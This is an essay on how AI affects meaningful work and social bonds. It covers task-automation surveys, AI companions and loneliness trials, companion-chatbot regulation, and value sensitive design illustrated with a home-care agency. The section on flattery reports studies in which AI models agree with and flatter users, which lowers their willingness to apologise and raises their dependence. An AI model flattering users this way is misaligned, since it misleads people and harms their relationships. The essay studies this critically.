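Whether automation makes work better or worse depends partly on which tasks it takes. Optimists expect machines to take the drudgery and leave people the interesting parts. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* by asking 202 American workers to rate familiar tasks from their own occupations. The study covered 171 tasks, with 33 questions about each, including whether it was pointless, whether it made the worker happy and how much freedom it allowed.

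To cover more of the economy, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the part of workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They then used an index based on patents to identify tasks likely to be exposed to AI, and compared these with the other tasks. A task is exposed if AI could plausibly do it or greatly speed it up.

The tasks more exposed to AI, such as an art director's first layout for a page, scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. The less exposed tasks, such as counselling a student, scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. Ranjit and colleagues warn of "mass demoralization", in which people keep their jobs but lose the sense that the work is theirs.

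The results for happiness and freedom held up when the researchers used only the human ratings, but the result for creativity did not. The differences may also be small, since the researchers counted anything above a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. More importantly, a task's exposure to AI doesn't mean that workers will lose what they value in it. An art director who gets ten rough layouts from AI in a minute may enjoy choosing among them, or may miss drawing them. The workers rated their tasks as they were, so the study can't show which will happen.

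*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations about 844 tasks that can be done on a computer. Respondents first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want AI to do all of it.

The average rating of desire for automation was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks but reached 4 for only about 7%, so the enthusiasm was mostly mild. In the arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks rated above the midpoint. People were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed, although the link was modest. The most common reason for wanting automation, chosen in 69% of favourable responses, was to free time for more valuable work.

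That reason assumes that workers will control the time they save. A carer at the home-care agency who welcomed the planning software in a survey could reasonably feel cheated once her employer filled the saved time with more visits.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts to rate what the technology could do. The ratings were only weakly related to what workers wanted, so the tasks machines could do best were not especially the ones workers wanted to hand over. Start-ups did not correct this mismatch. Among companies backed by Y Combinator, a large start-up investor, 41% of the matches between a company and a task involved tasks workers were reluctant to automate. For nearly half of all tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

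The experts' ratings, from early 2025, are now well out of date. Workers' wishes may last longer, but some respondents may have hidden their views for fear of losing their jobs. Respondents were also only imagining the automation, as in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. As a practical way around this, Ranjit and colleagues suggest letting workers mark the stages of a job that they want to do themselves and limiting the AI to suggestions there. The home-care agency could let its carers do the same. They might well give the mileage forms to the AI and keep the conversation for themselves, which is roughly the reverse of what the companion device does.

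### The case for a life without work

All this assumes that work is worth protecting. Danaher, who helped develop the idea of the achievement gap, argued in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work is bad for people on the whole and that they should welcome its decline. Work here means using a skill for economic reward. *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) sets out Danaher's argument and then criticises it.

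Most people work because they need the money, under a boss they didn't choose, for most of their waking week. Many think their own job is pointless, and others burn out in jobs they believe in. Skill, contribution, community and status don't require a wage. A woman who looks after her father, runs a choir or restores a canal can have all of them, with more say over how she does it. If people rarely find these goods outside work, that may be because work takes up their time. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh adds that if jobs were the only thing of value, we should smoke more and become more obese, since illness creates jobs too.

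The economist Daniel Susskind argues in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023) that the relationship between work and meaning is far less clear than people suppose and varies among workers and over time. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers a world where nobody has needed a job for a long time. He argues that the harms of unemployment today may not carry over to that world, because they depend on living in a society where other people work.

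This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to preserve jobs for the sake of meaning. It is especially strong when a job involves little skill, credit or choice, because a worker who loses that job loses little except her pay.

Evidence on unemployment seems at first to refute the idea that people can live well without jobs. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who link the loss of working-class jobs in the United States to "deaths of despair". They argue that jobs supported marriages, communities and self-respect, and that losing these did more damage than losing the money. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had plenty of free time but borrowed fewer library books than before, even after the library stopped charging for loans. So free time doesn't automatically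 lead people to better pursuits.

But the villagers were also poor and anxious, and neither case shows what people would do with free time and a secure income. Retirement is a closer comparison. Using German survey data, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Their days hardly changed, since they weren't working before or after, so they were probably more satisfied because nobody expects a retired person to have a job. This supports Bostrom, because it suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to meet a social expectation, which a society could drop.

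Retirement is a poor guide to life in a world without work. Pensioners can feel that they have earned their rest, and many can look back on a career, while a 25-year-old whom no employer has ever needed can do neither. No modern society has made work optional for everyone, so the evidence can't show whether people in one would flourish or feel aimless. Knell and Rüther (2023) argue that a life without wage work would lose certain sources of meaning but could still be meaningful enough.

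Danaher's case also faces two difficulties. First, automation may not stop at paid work. If a machine can restore the canal or write the choir's music, achievement gaps could open in leisure as well, as Danaher and Nyholm acknowledge. Second, the free time has to be funded. *Work, Play, Reality*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, expresses doubt that replacing workers would raise productivity enough to pay for a basic income that covers their lost earnings, because a lot of automation displaces people without producing much more. Very capable AI could change that, but people who lose their jobs before it does would still need an income.

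Scripter's main reply concerns these people. If the importance of work depends on the surrounding society, work matters a great deal to anyone who loses it while most others still have it, because employers and neighbours still treat a job as a sign of worth. Meaning also builds up over a life. A woman who has been a carer for twenty years has a reputation, a set of stories and a view of herself that she can't transfer to pottery, so she has still lost something even if pottery becomes a new source of meaning.

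This reply doesn't rule out Danaher's long-term hope, but it implies that redundancy is a poor way to pursue it. If software saves the home-care agency a fifth of its carers' time, the agency could dismiss one carer in five or give all of them a four-day week on the same pay. The shorter week would let carers try other ways of spending their time while they still had a job, an income and colleagues who knew what they were good at.

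## Social bonds when machines stand in for people

Work brings people together whether or not they would have sought each other out. Carers at the home-care agency know one another because they cover each other's shifts, and a client knows her carer because she needs help washing. Social bonds like these last because people meet repeatedly, each needs something from the other (even if only conversation), and they put up with some inconvenience and conflict, such as a lift to the hospital at a bad time or a quarrel that both get over.

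Close ties with family, partners and good friends usually involve all three. Slight ties, such as a customer's with her pharmacist, form in shops, offices and streets and rest mostly on repeated contact. Automation can weaken slight ties by removing the reason to meet. For example, a self-checkout replaces the cashier, and an office worker asks a chatbot instead of a colleague about a spreadsheet. Close ties are less exposed because people go out of their way to see those they are close to. But AI can take over part of what close friends do, such as listening and giving advice, and may make the difficult parts of friendship seem less worth the effort.

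People began talking less years before chatbots arrived. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, which found that the number of words they spoke per day fell by an average of 338 every year from 2005 to 2019, a total drop of 28%. Valeria Pfeifer, the psychologist who led the analysis, suspects that people now type some of what they used to say.

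### The argument from mutual need

Suppose an AI assistant explains official letters more clearly than a neighbour, gives sounder advice than a sister and is awake at three in the morning. The argument from mutual need holds that people could lose something even so:

1. Bonds form and last largely because people need one another, which gives them occasions to meet.
2. Machines will meet many of these needs well enough that people stop turning to each other.
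3. People will not create enough new occasions by choice to make up for the lost ones.
4. So people will have fewer or weaker bonds, even if each person is served better.

Automation can weaken social bonds even when nobody makes a mistake. A client who asks her device to read a letter gets an answer at once, but the neighbour who used to read her letters loses a small chore, an excuse to visit and the knowledge that someone relies on him. He had no part in her decision and may not know about it. Asking users whether they are satisfied would therefore miss the part of the loss that falls on other people.

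The first premise is overstated. Many friendships last for decades although neither friend needs anything practical from the other, and need can also spoil a relationship, as when someone has to keep asking her brother for money. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) suggests that regular contact can be enough to help. It describes an experiment that randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text an unfamiliar student every day for two weeks, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

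These students had no practical need of each other, but the researchers had arranged a daily appointment for them. A choir or a lunch club can also give people a regular time to meet, so people can stop needing each other in practical ways without losing their bonds if something else brings them together.

The experiment also supports part of the premise. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suggests that giving support makes people feel they matter, and that a chatbot offers no chance to give it. This explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison was also not perfectly even. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human pairs had met briefly face to face, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

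### What happens when people give up AI

The second and third premises are about behaviour, and one trial tested both. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company, as 84% said productivity was their most frequent use.

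Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another). They also felt more supported and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial, when participants were free to use AI again. Mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

Some participants replaced AI with people, for instance asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. This supports the second premise. But only 7.7% of the fourteen-day group's written answers mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some who gave up AI for two weeks may have made a point of seeing friends. More people dropped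 out of the one-day group, which adds some uncertainty.

In this trial, whatever time AI saved was not going to friends, which counts against a common reply to the third premise, that relief from practical need frees people for relationships they choose. If the time had been going to friends, participants who gave up ChatGPT should have had less time for them. Instead, they saw more people, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they worked.

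The reply is stronger for people whose practical needs take up most of their time with others. A daughter who spends every Sunday on her mother's paperwork could spend the day talking to her instead. A blind man who no longer has to ask friends to read his post can meet them on more equal terms. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), though mostly about the dangers, accepts that AI companions might particularly help people whose disabilities keep them out of ordinary social life. But a world of chosen relationships suits people who are good at starting them. A shy man may find it much easier to knock on a neighbour's door with a broken radio than to ask for company.

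The argument's conclusion is also compatible with the possibility that each person might be "served better", but people disagree about whether a machine's company can count as that. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to map the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Disputes about AI and relationships depended more on values and definitions than disputes about jobs or human extinction did. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, cited measured reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest the measurements, but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the good that people sought, which more trials measuring loneliness wouldn't settle.

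The argument holds only in a modest form. AI removes some of the occasions on which people meet, and people don't automatically replace those occasions. The loss so far looks small, and deliberate arrangements could probably make up for some of it.

### Companions and loneliness

AI companions are chatbots designed for friendship or romance, and people often use them because they are lonely. The best-known evidence that they help is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the AI and from 38.4 to 31.3 with a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people chatting with the AI and 46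 chatting with a person.

Another experiment compared an AI companion with a formal assistant built on the same model. The companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by 2.1, and most of the difference seemed to come from whether people felt heard.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial. The 314 people who chatted with an AI companion every day and finished the trial were on average six points less lonely after a session than before it. But over the week, loneliness fell at least as fast in a control group that only answered questions. The trial therefore shows that people could get relief from a session every day, but there was little sign that the relief accumulated.

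OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a longer trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. For four weeks, 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused either change.

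The more widely reported finding is that participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Those who used voice did a little better than those who used text, but this advantage faded with heavy use. Participants chose how long to chat, however, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to chat.

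Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, avoided part of this problem by controlling how friendly the AI was. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder in small steps, then had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had used the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended and wanted more AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less.

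Using friendlier AI for ten minutes a day over a month neither improved nor harmed people's emotional health or social lives by any measure the researchers used. This counts against the idea that AI companions quickly replace friends, although such brief use leaves people plenty of time for their friends.

Studies lasting about a year are less reassuring. The psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people who felt emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and that people who used chatbots more for company felt more isolated four months later. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the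 follow-up, users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

Neither study assigned people to use a companion, so neither can rule out another cause, such as a divorce or a move to a new city. In the Character.AI study, nearly two-thirds of the original sample was missing from the second survey, and the researchers measured chatbot use and time with people at the same moment. The associations were also weak.

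### How relief and displacement can both be true

Short trials find that AI companions relieve loneliness, while long surveys link them to more of it. These findings are compatible because the relief is real and immediate, but the harm takes months to appear. De Freitas and colleagues note that loneliness drives people to seek company, much as hunger drives them to eat. Someone who feels better after an evening with a chatbot may therefore not call her friend. Missing one call does no harm, but after forty the friend may have stopped expecting to hear from her, leaving her with fewer people to call when the chatbot isn't enough.

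Kirk and colleagues' findings suggest that people might keep using an AI companion because their desire for its company can grow even as they enjoy it less. If so, continued use is poor evidence that they are still benefiting.

The effect also depends on what the companion replaces. It can be better than an evening alone but worse than one with a friend. When the home-care agency replaces a client's visits with the device, she loses company immediately, even though her own habits haven't changed. Dunn warns that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who have the most to gain but may also be more vulnerable to further isolation.

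Experiments provide much stronger evidence that AI companions bring relief than that they displace human company. Only one trial covered here found that removing AI led to more human company, and it studied general assistants, which participants used mostly for practical tasks.

### Flattery and making up after a quarrel

Bonds also depend on people's willingness to repair them. After a quarrel, someone has to consider that she may have been wrong and make the first move. AI models often discourage this by agreeing with users or flattering them too much, a tendency called sycophancy.

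Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They chose posts in which the community had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

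Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how this affects users. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a more critical AI. Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower with the flattering AI in the imagined disputes, but only 10% lower in the real quarrels, which are the most relevant. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again.

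In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the replies and found that the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This could explain why users were less inclined to apologise.

The experiments measured people's intentions but not whether they actually apologised. They also compared flattery with criticism, so part of the gap may exist because criticism made people more willing to apologise. A person's friends may flatter her too, since they hear only one side. The human advice in the comparison of models came from Reddit users and professional columnists, who had no friendship to protect.

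In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by testing a flattering AI against a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking sides. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. This suggests that losing frank advice may matter more than being flattered.

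Over three weeks, though, flattery did affect how people felt about their relationships. In a trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues had participants discuss personal dilemmas with an AI in 12 sessions. Those with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but they spent just as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the flattering AI expected a friend or relative to take more effort to understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

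A fifth of a point is a small difference, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow. But it suggests a kind of erosion in which people see their friends as often as before and enjoy it less because a machine has raised their expectations. Counting visits or phone calls would not detect this change.

### Remedies for companionship

Kirk and others proposed socioaffective alignment as a general aim for designers in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). Aligning an AI system usually means getting it to pursue human goals, assuming those goals are stable and independent of the system. An AI companion breaks this assumption because it changes what its user wants. Socioaffective alignment means serving people's goals while accounting for how the AI and the user's social and psychological life influence each other.

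In practice, a developer would have to judge a companion by how users are doing after some months, including whether they still see friends, as well as by how they rate a conversation. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives a good reason to do this, because first impressions exaggerated the appeal of the friendlier AI and people warmed to the colder versions over time. But the trial did not test a companion designed on these principles. Such a companion could also be paternalistic. For example, a woman who has decided she prefers her device to her sister may not want it to keep suggesting that she call her sister.

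Some direct evidence supports prompting users towards other people. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the other half used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The participants already had a person to talk to and a reason to talk, which the loneliest users may lack. The home-care agency could supply both by having its device introduce two clients who follow the same football team and arrange a weekly call between them, much as the UBC researchers paired students.

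Letting users choose a less flattering AI looks much less promising. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and critical versions, 55% chose the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easy to talk to. Developers would probably have to reduce flattery in the model itself.

Limits on session length are easy to write into law, but the evidence for them is weak. Heavy users fared worse in the OpenAI and MIT trial, but nobody has shown that cutting their hours would help. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, how much people benefited from giving up AI didn't depend on how many minutes a day they had been using it. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more, which suggests that established habits matter more than long sessions.

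California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a user could reasonably think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The reminder may help a teenager who chats all night, but the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, so it would miss most of the use that researchers have studied.

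Disclosure is also unlikely to weaken the effect of flattery much. When Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person, flattery had about the same effect on both groups. Disclosure still matters for honesty, since people are entitled to know what they are talking to.

California has since gone further for children. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 1119, which requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law was part of a package that also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). These measures are too new for anyone to know whether they protect children's friendships, and they do little for lonely older adults.

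China's internet regulator addressed displacement more directly in its December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction. The ban comes closest to addressing the concern about mutual need, but it would be hard to enforce because a company can displace people's friends without intending to. Regulators could instead require large providers to survey a sample of users every few months about how often they see other people, and to publish the results.

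## Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design turns values into design requirements before a product is built, whereas break reminders and most other remedies for AI companions correct existing products. Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn, David Hendry and others have developed the approach since the mid-1990s. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) want designers to judge a system by human values as well as by its reliability, efficiency and correctness.

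### Three kinds of investigation

Designers carry out conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, in any order, and repeat them as they learn more. The home-care agency could use all three on its visit planner.

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the planner affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. They separate direct stakeholders, who use the system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but rarely or never use it. Carers and office staff are direct stakeholders, while the client is only an indirect one, even though the planner determines who washes her and when. Friedman and colleagues cite a project on a phone app for bus passengers in which this analysis showed that drivers were key indirect stakeholders.

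Designers also distinguish their own values from those of stakeholders and from those the project has openly committed to. For example, members of a team that built a simulation for planning land use and transport leaned towards protecting the environment. Because the project was committed to treating competing views even-handedly, they regularly reviewed the design to check that it did so.

An empirical investigation means finding out what people think and do. The agency's designers might go on rounds with carers, and ask clients whether it is all right for the planner to send someone new, and why. They could also write a story about life after ten years with the planner and ask people to respond. A story would work well here because most of the harm to clients would build up slowly.

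In a technical investigation, designers examine how features of an existing or planned system support or hinder the values. They might find that the current planner has no field for a client's preferred carer, so the office can't respect her preference even if everyone there wants to.

### When values conflict

A client wants her carer to stay when she needs help, and the next client wants the same carer to arrive on time. Families may want proof of every visit, while carers may not want the agency to track them. Designers can narrow the options with a technique called "value dams and flows". They first remove any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams), then favour the remaining options that many people like (the flows). If six carers in a hundred strongly object to continuous location tracking, the agency drops it and might instead have carers check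 in with a tap at the client's door.

The technique stops a majority from outvoting people on things that matter a great deal to them, but it protects strong objections whether or not they are justified. Suppose a few clients strongly object to black carers. Applied mechanically, the technique would remove every rota that might send them one. The agency should refuse because carers are owed equal respect too, but that principle has to come from outside the technique.

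Designers can also change the rules around a technology. At a large software company, the designers of a knowledge-sharing system had to balance reputation, privacy and awareness of colleagues' work. They combined features such as anonymous posting with management policies on how contributions would count in annual reviews. The agency could similarly record visit times to reassure families but bar managers from using those times to rate carers.

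Some conflicts will remain. For these, Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, report that Friedman and Hendry suggest either concentrating on actions that people can share or pausing until they agree. Pausing tends to favour people who are happy with the current arrangement.

### From dignity to a minimum visit length

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's *value hierarchy* helps designers turn an abstract value into something an engineer can build. The top level is values, the middle level is norms (what to do or avoid for the sake of a value), and the bottom level is design requirements (what the product must do). IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* gives the example of autonomy. One norm is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and a matching requirement is that the system always shows the available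 options.

To build a hierarchy for the planner, the agency first has to decide what dignity means during a home visit. It might decide that carers should treat the client as a person with her own plans for the day and a say in how it goes. The lower levels in the table follow from that definition, but the numbers are invented. A real agency should find its own by observing how long an unhurried wash takes.

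| Norm, for the sake of dignity | Requirement for the planner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Do not rush her through washing | A visit that includes washing lasts at least 30 minutes, not counting travel | Try to book 20 minutes, which the planner must refuse |
| Let the visit follow how she is that day | The carer can add up to 20 minutes with one tap, without permission or loss of pay | Extend 50 visits in a trial, then check the rota and the payslips |
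| Do not make her undress for one stranger after another | No more than three carers wash her in any four weeks, unless she agrees | Count the names in a month's rota |
| Treat her time as worth as much as the agency's | She chooses a one-hour arrival window and gets a call if the carer will miss it | Delay 20 visits in a trial and count the calls |

These requirements can conflict. A carer who adds 20 minutes for one client may miss the next client's window. The planner therefore needs a further requirement, such as leaving 40 minutes of every shift unbooked, so that carers can extend one visit without disrupting another.

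The hierarchy is also useful when someone wants to change a requirement, because it records what the requirement is for. Some clients like a quick wash and then to be left in peace. The 30-minute minimum exists to stop carers from rushing people, so the agency can waive it for a client who asks, with no loss of dignity. A manager can't use the same reasoning to waive it because a shift is short of staff.

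### How the client still becomes a parcel

A visit can pass every test and leave the client unharmed even if the carer treats the client as an object. For example, the carer might arrive within the window and be one of the client's three regulars, but chat to a colleague through an earpiece while washing the client and never ask whether the water is too hot. She might finish in 22 minutes and spend the other eight on her notes, seeing no reason to extend the visit although she could.

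Much of the loss occurred between the norms and the requirements. The designers turned "do not rush her" into a requirement of 30 minutes because a planner can count minutes but can't detect attention. As IoF2020 notes, each level is translated, not deduced, from the one above. A product can therefore meet every requirement and still fail the norm.

Another part of the value was lost earlier, when the norms were derived from dignity. None of the four norms requires the carer to talk to the client or ask what she wants, although recognition respect plainly calls for it. The designers may have left this out because they were designing a planner, and a planner can't make anyone considerate. Each norm is reasonable, but the four together don't fully cover dignity. This kind of gap is harder to notice because no test covers it.

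The agency can lose the value again after launch if managers start to equate dignity with 30 minutes, as in the value capture Nguyen describes.

The best safeguard is to check the value itself as well as the requirements. Every few months, someone other than the carers' manager could sit in on a few visits, if the clients agree, and ask the clients afterwards whether the carer listened. If the answers are bad even though the planner passes every test, the designers need to return to the norms. The agency shouldn't turn the answers into a score for each carer, because that would give carers a reason to coach their clients. Carers may also need better training, since the planner can only give them time to be respectful.

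### AI for prayer

The mere presence of a technology may threaten some values. For *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) began by asking eight young Korean Christians to keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks. From the diaries and interviews, the researchers identified four values: self-reflection, serenity, community and authenticity, which participants described as sincerity and a genuine connection with God. One man had tried a ChatGPT-based tool that wrote prayers for him and found that it left him no room to work through his own situation. He preferred a Bible app that asked him questions.

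The researchers then drew up four AI concepts, none of which they built. *Daily Thankful* would search a user's messages and photos for things to be grateful for. *Prayer of the Past* would bring back old journal entries, *Question for Your Prayer* would ask probing questions, and *Prayer of the Other* would show related prayers by other people. The researchers had planned one concept for each value, but they came to think that they could not design a feature for authenticity, because any technology might disrupt it. They instead treated authenticity as a concern for all four designs and tried to leave users in charge.

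When 21 Korean Christians discussed the concepts, many felt that AI would make prayer less authentic, especially if it took the lead. Some objected that *Daily Thankful* would take over looking back on the day for things to be thankful for, which they saw as the point of a prayer of thanks. Another participant worried that AI might turn prayer into "seeking advice". Others saw benefits, including a woman who expected to tell an AI things she found hard to tell people. Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should treat leaving AI out as a legitimate design choice, and that some inconvenience is worth keeping.

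However, 14 of the 21 participants said they would be willing to use *Daily Thankful*, more than for any other concept. A company that counted only likely users would build it. Participants reacted to storyboards and might feel differently after a month of real use. They were also all fairly young and from one religious culture, and the researchers wanted to provoke discussion more than to generalise.

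The study still gives good reason for empirical work. Friedman and Kahn's best-known list of values for designers, which grew to thirteen, includes privacy, trust and autonomy but not authenticity or dignity. A team working only from the list could have missed what these participants cared about most. Similarly, a team using only the list to design the agency's companion device could miss that some clients value a visit because a person came.

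### Objections to the method

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that value sensitive design needs an ethical theory, because without one it offers no way to decide which values should take priority. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* describes the related problem that designers may treat what stakeholders value as what they ought to value.

Friedman and Hendry reply that moral philosophers disagree with one another, and that a method open to different theories is more adaptable. Aimee van Wynsberghe, for example, used care ethics as the basis for her work on healthcare robots. Cociancig and Heuer add that when AI projects did adopt a theory, the only practical effect was to replace the usual list of values with another list and its priorities. This is a good reply to the demand for a single theory, since the agency can't use a moral theory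 to work out whether a wash needs 25 minutes or 30. But a project team still has to decide which demands it will refuse on moral grounds, as the example of the clients who objected to black carers shows.

*Value-sensitive design and global digital health* suggests that designers should start by identifying moral values, and notes that some authors have counted morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. Separating rights from preferences is sensible but easy to overdo in care work. If a client has always had tea before anyone touches her, washing her first may feel like a small insult, because for her the tea is part of being treated with respect.

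In 2012, Alan Borning, who helped develop the method, and Michael Muller argued that it made overly strong claims about universal values and that published studies muted participants' voices. The founders have largely conceded the first point. Friedman, Kahn and Borning wrote in 2006 that certain values are universally held, although cultures express them differently, but by 2019 Friedman and Hendry declined to give a definitive answer on whether any values are universal. The prayer study shows how researchers can respond to the second criticism. It quotes participants at length, including those who disagree with one another, and states which of the researchers are Christian, although the researchers still choose what to quote.

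The method's founders accept the objection about power. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that value sensitive design had not directly addressed power. Many projects assumed that the research team's practices, the organisation's policies or the law would support doing the right thing. The workshop made power a topic for research, which is honest but doesn't yet solve the problem. At the agency, designers could interview every carer about unpaid overtime and the manager could still ignore the results. Carers and clients would be better protected if their representatives could block a change to the planner, but the method doesn't require this. Commercial pressure on designers makes the problem worse.

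There is also little evidence that the resulting products protect human values. Friedman and colleagues explain that the early projects were proofs of concept, meant to answer claims that designers couldn't deal with values explicitly. That was a reasonable aim in the 1990s, but after three decades the method needs stronger evidence. The workshop called for a collection of both failed and successful projects, and proposed testing whether stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of ordinary design. Acceptance is a weak measure, though, because people can get used to losing something they value.

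With enough branches, the agency could run a better test by giving the new planner to a random half of them and an ordinary planner to the rest, then comparing observed visits, clients' accounts and staff turnover after a year. The method's founders have the motto "progress, not perfection", which is a fair answer to anyone who expects a method to settle every moral question. But without such comparisons, it is hard to know how much more progress the method brings than a conscientious designer would make anyway.

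### Systems that learn

AI makes value sensitive design harder because a system that learns can lose the values its designers built into it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to select tax returns for closer inspection. To prevent bias, the designers remove ethnicity from the data, and then postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The network may still learn to behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote or foresaw, and people may not be able to find that rule by examining the network.

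Something similar could happen to the planner if it learned from past visits how long each one should take. Suppose carers under pressure cut most visits to the 30-minute minimum. The planner would learn to allot 30 minutes and book more visits into each shift, which would add to the pressure. Its schedules would still meet every requirement, but carers would no longer have time for longer visits.

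Umbrello and van de Poel recommend separating values that a design should promote from values that it must respect. Designers usually express the first kind as criteria to meet as fully as possible, and the second as constraints that every acceptable design must satisfy. For the planner, less driving is a criterion and the minimum visit length is a constraint, so it cannot cut a wash below that minimum to save fuel.

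They also want designers to start with small trials, then keep monitoring and redesigning the system throughout its life. Their example is a German app that collected health data from volunteers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Because of the emergency, it went straight into public use, which they think may have been unwise, since without a trial it is very hard to predict how people will respond to such an app. Monitoring also has to track the right measures. An agency that checked only for visits under 30 minutes would miss the planner's drift, which would show up in the average length.

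### A clearer process

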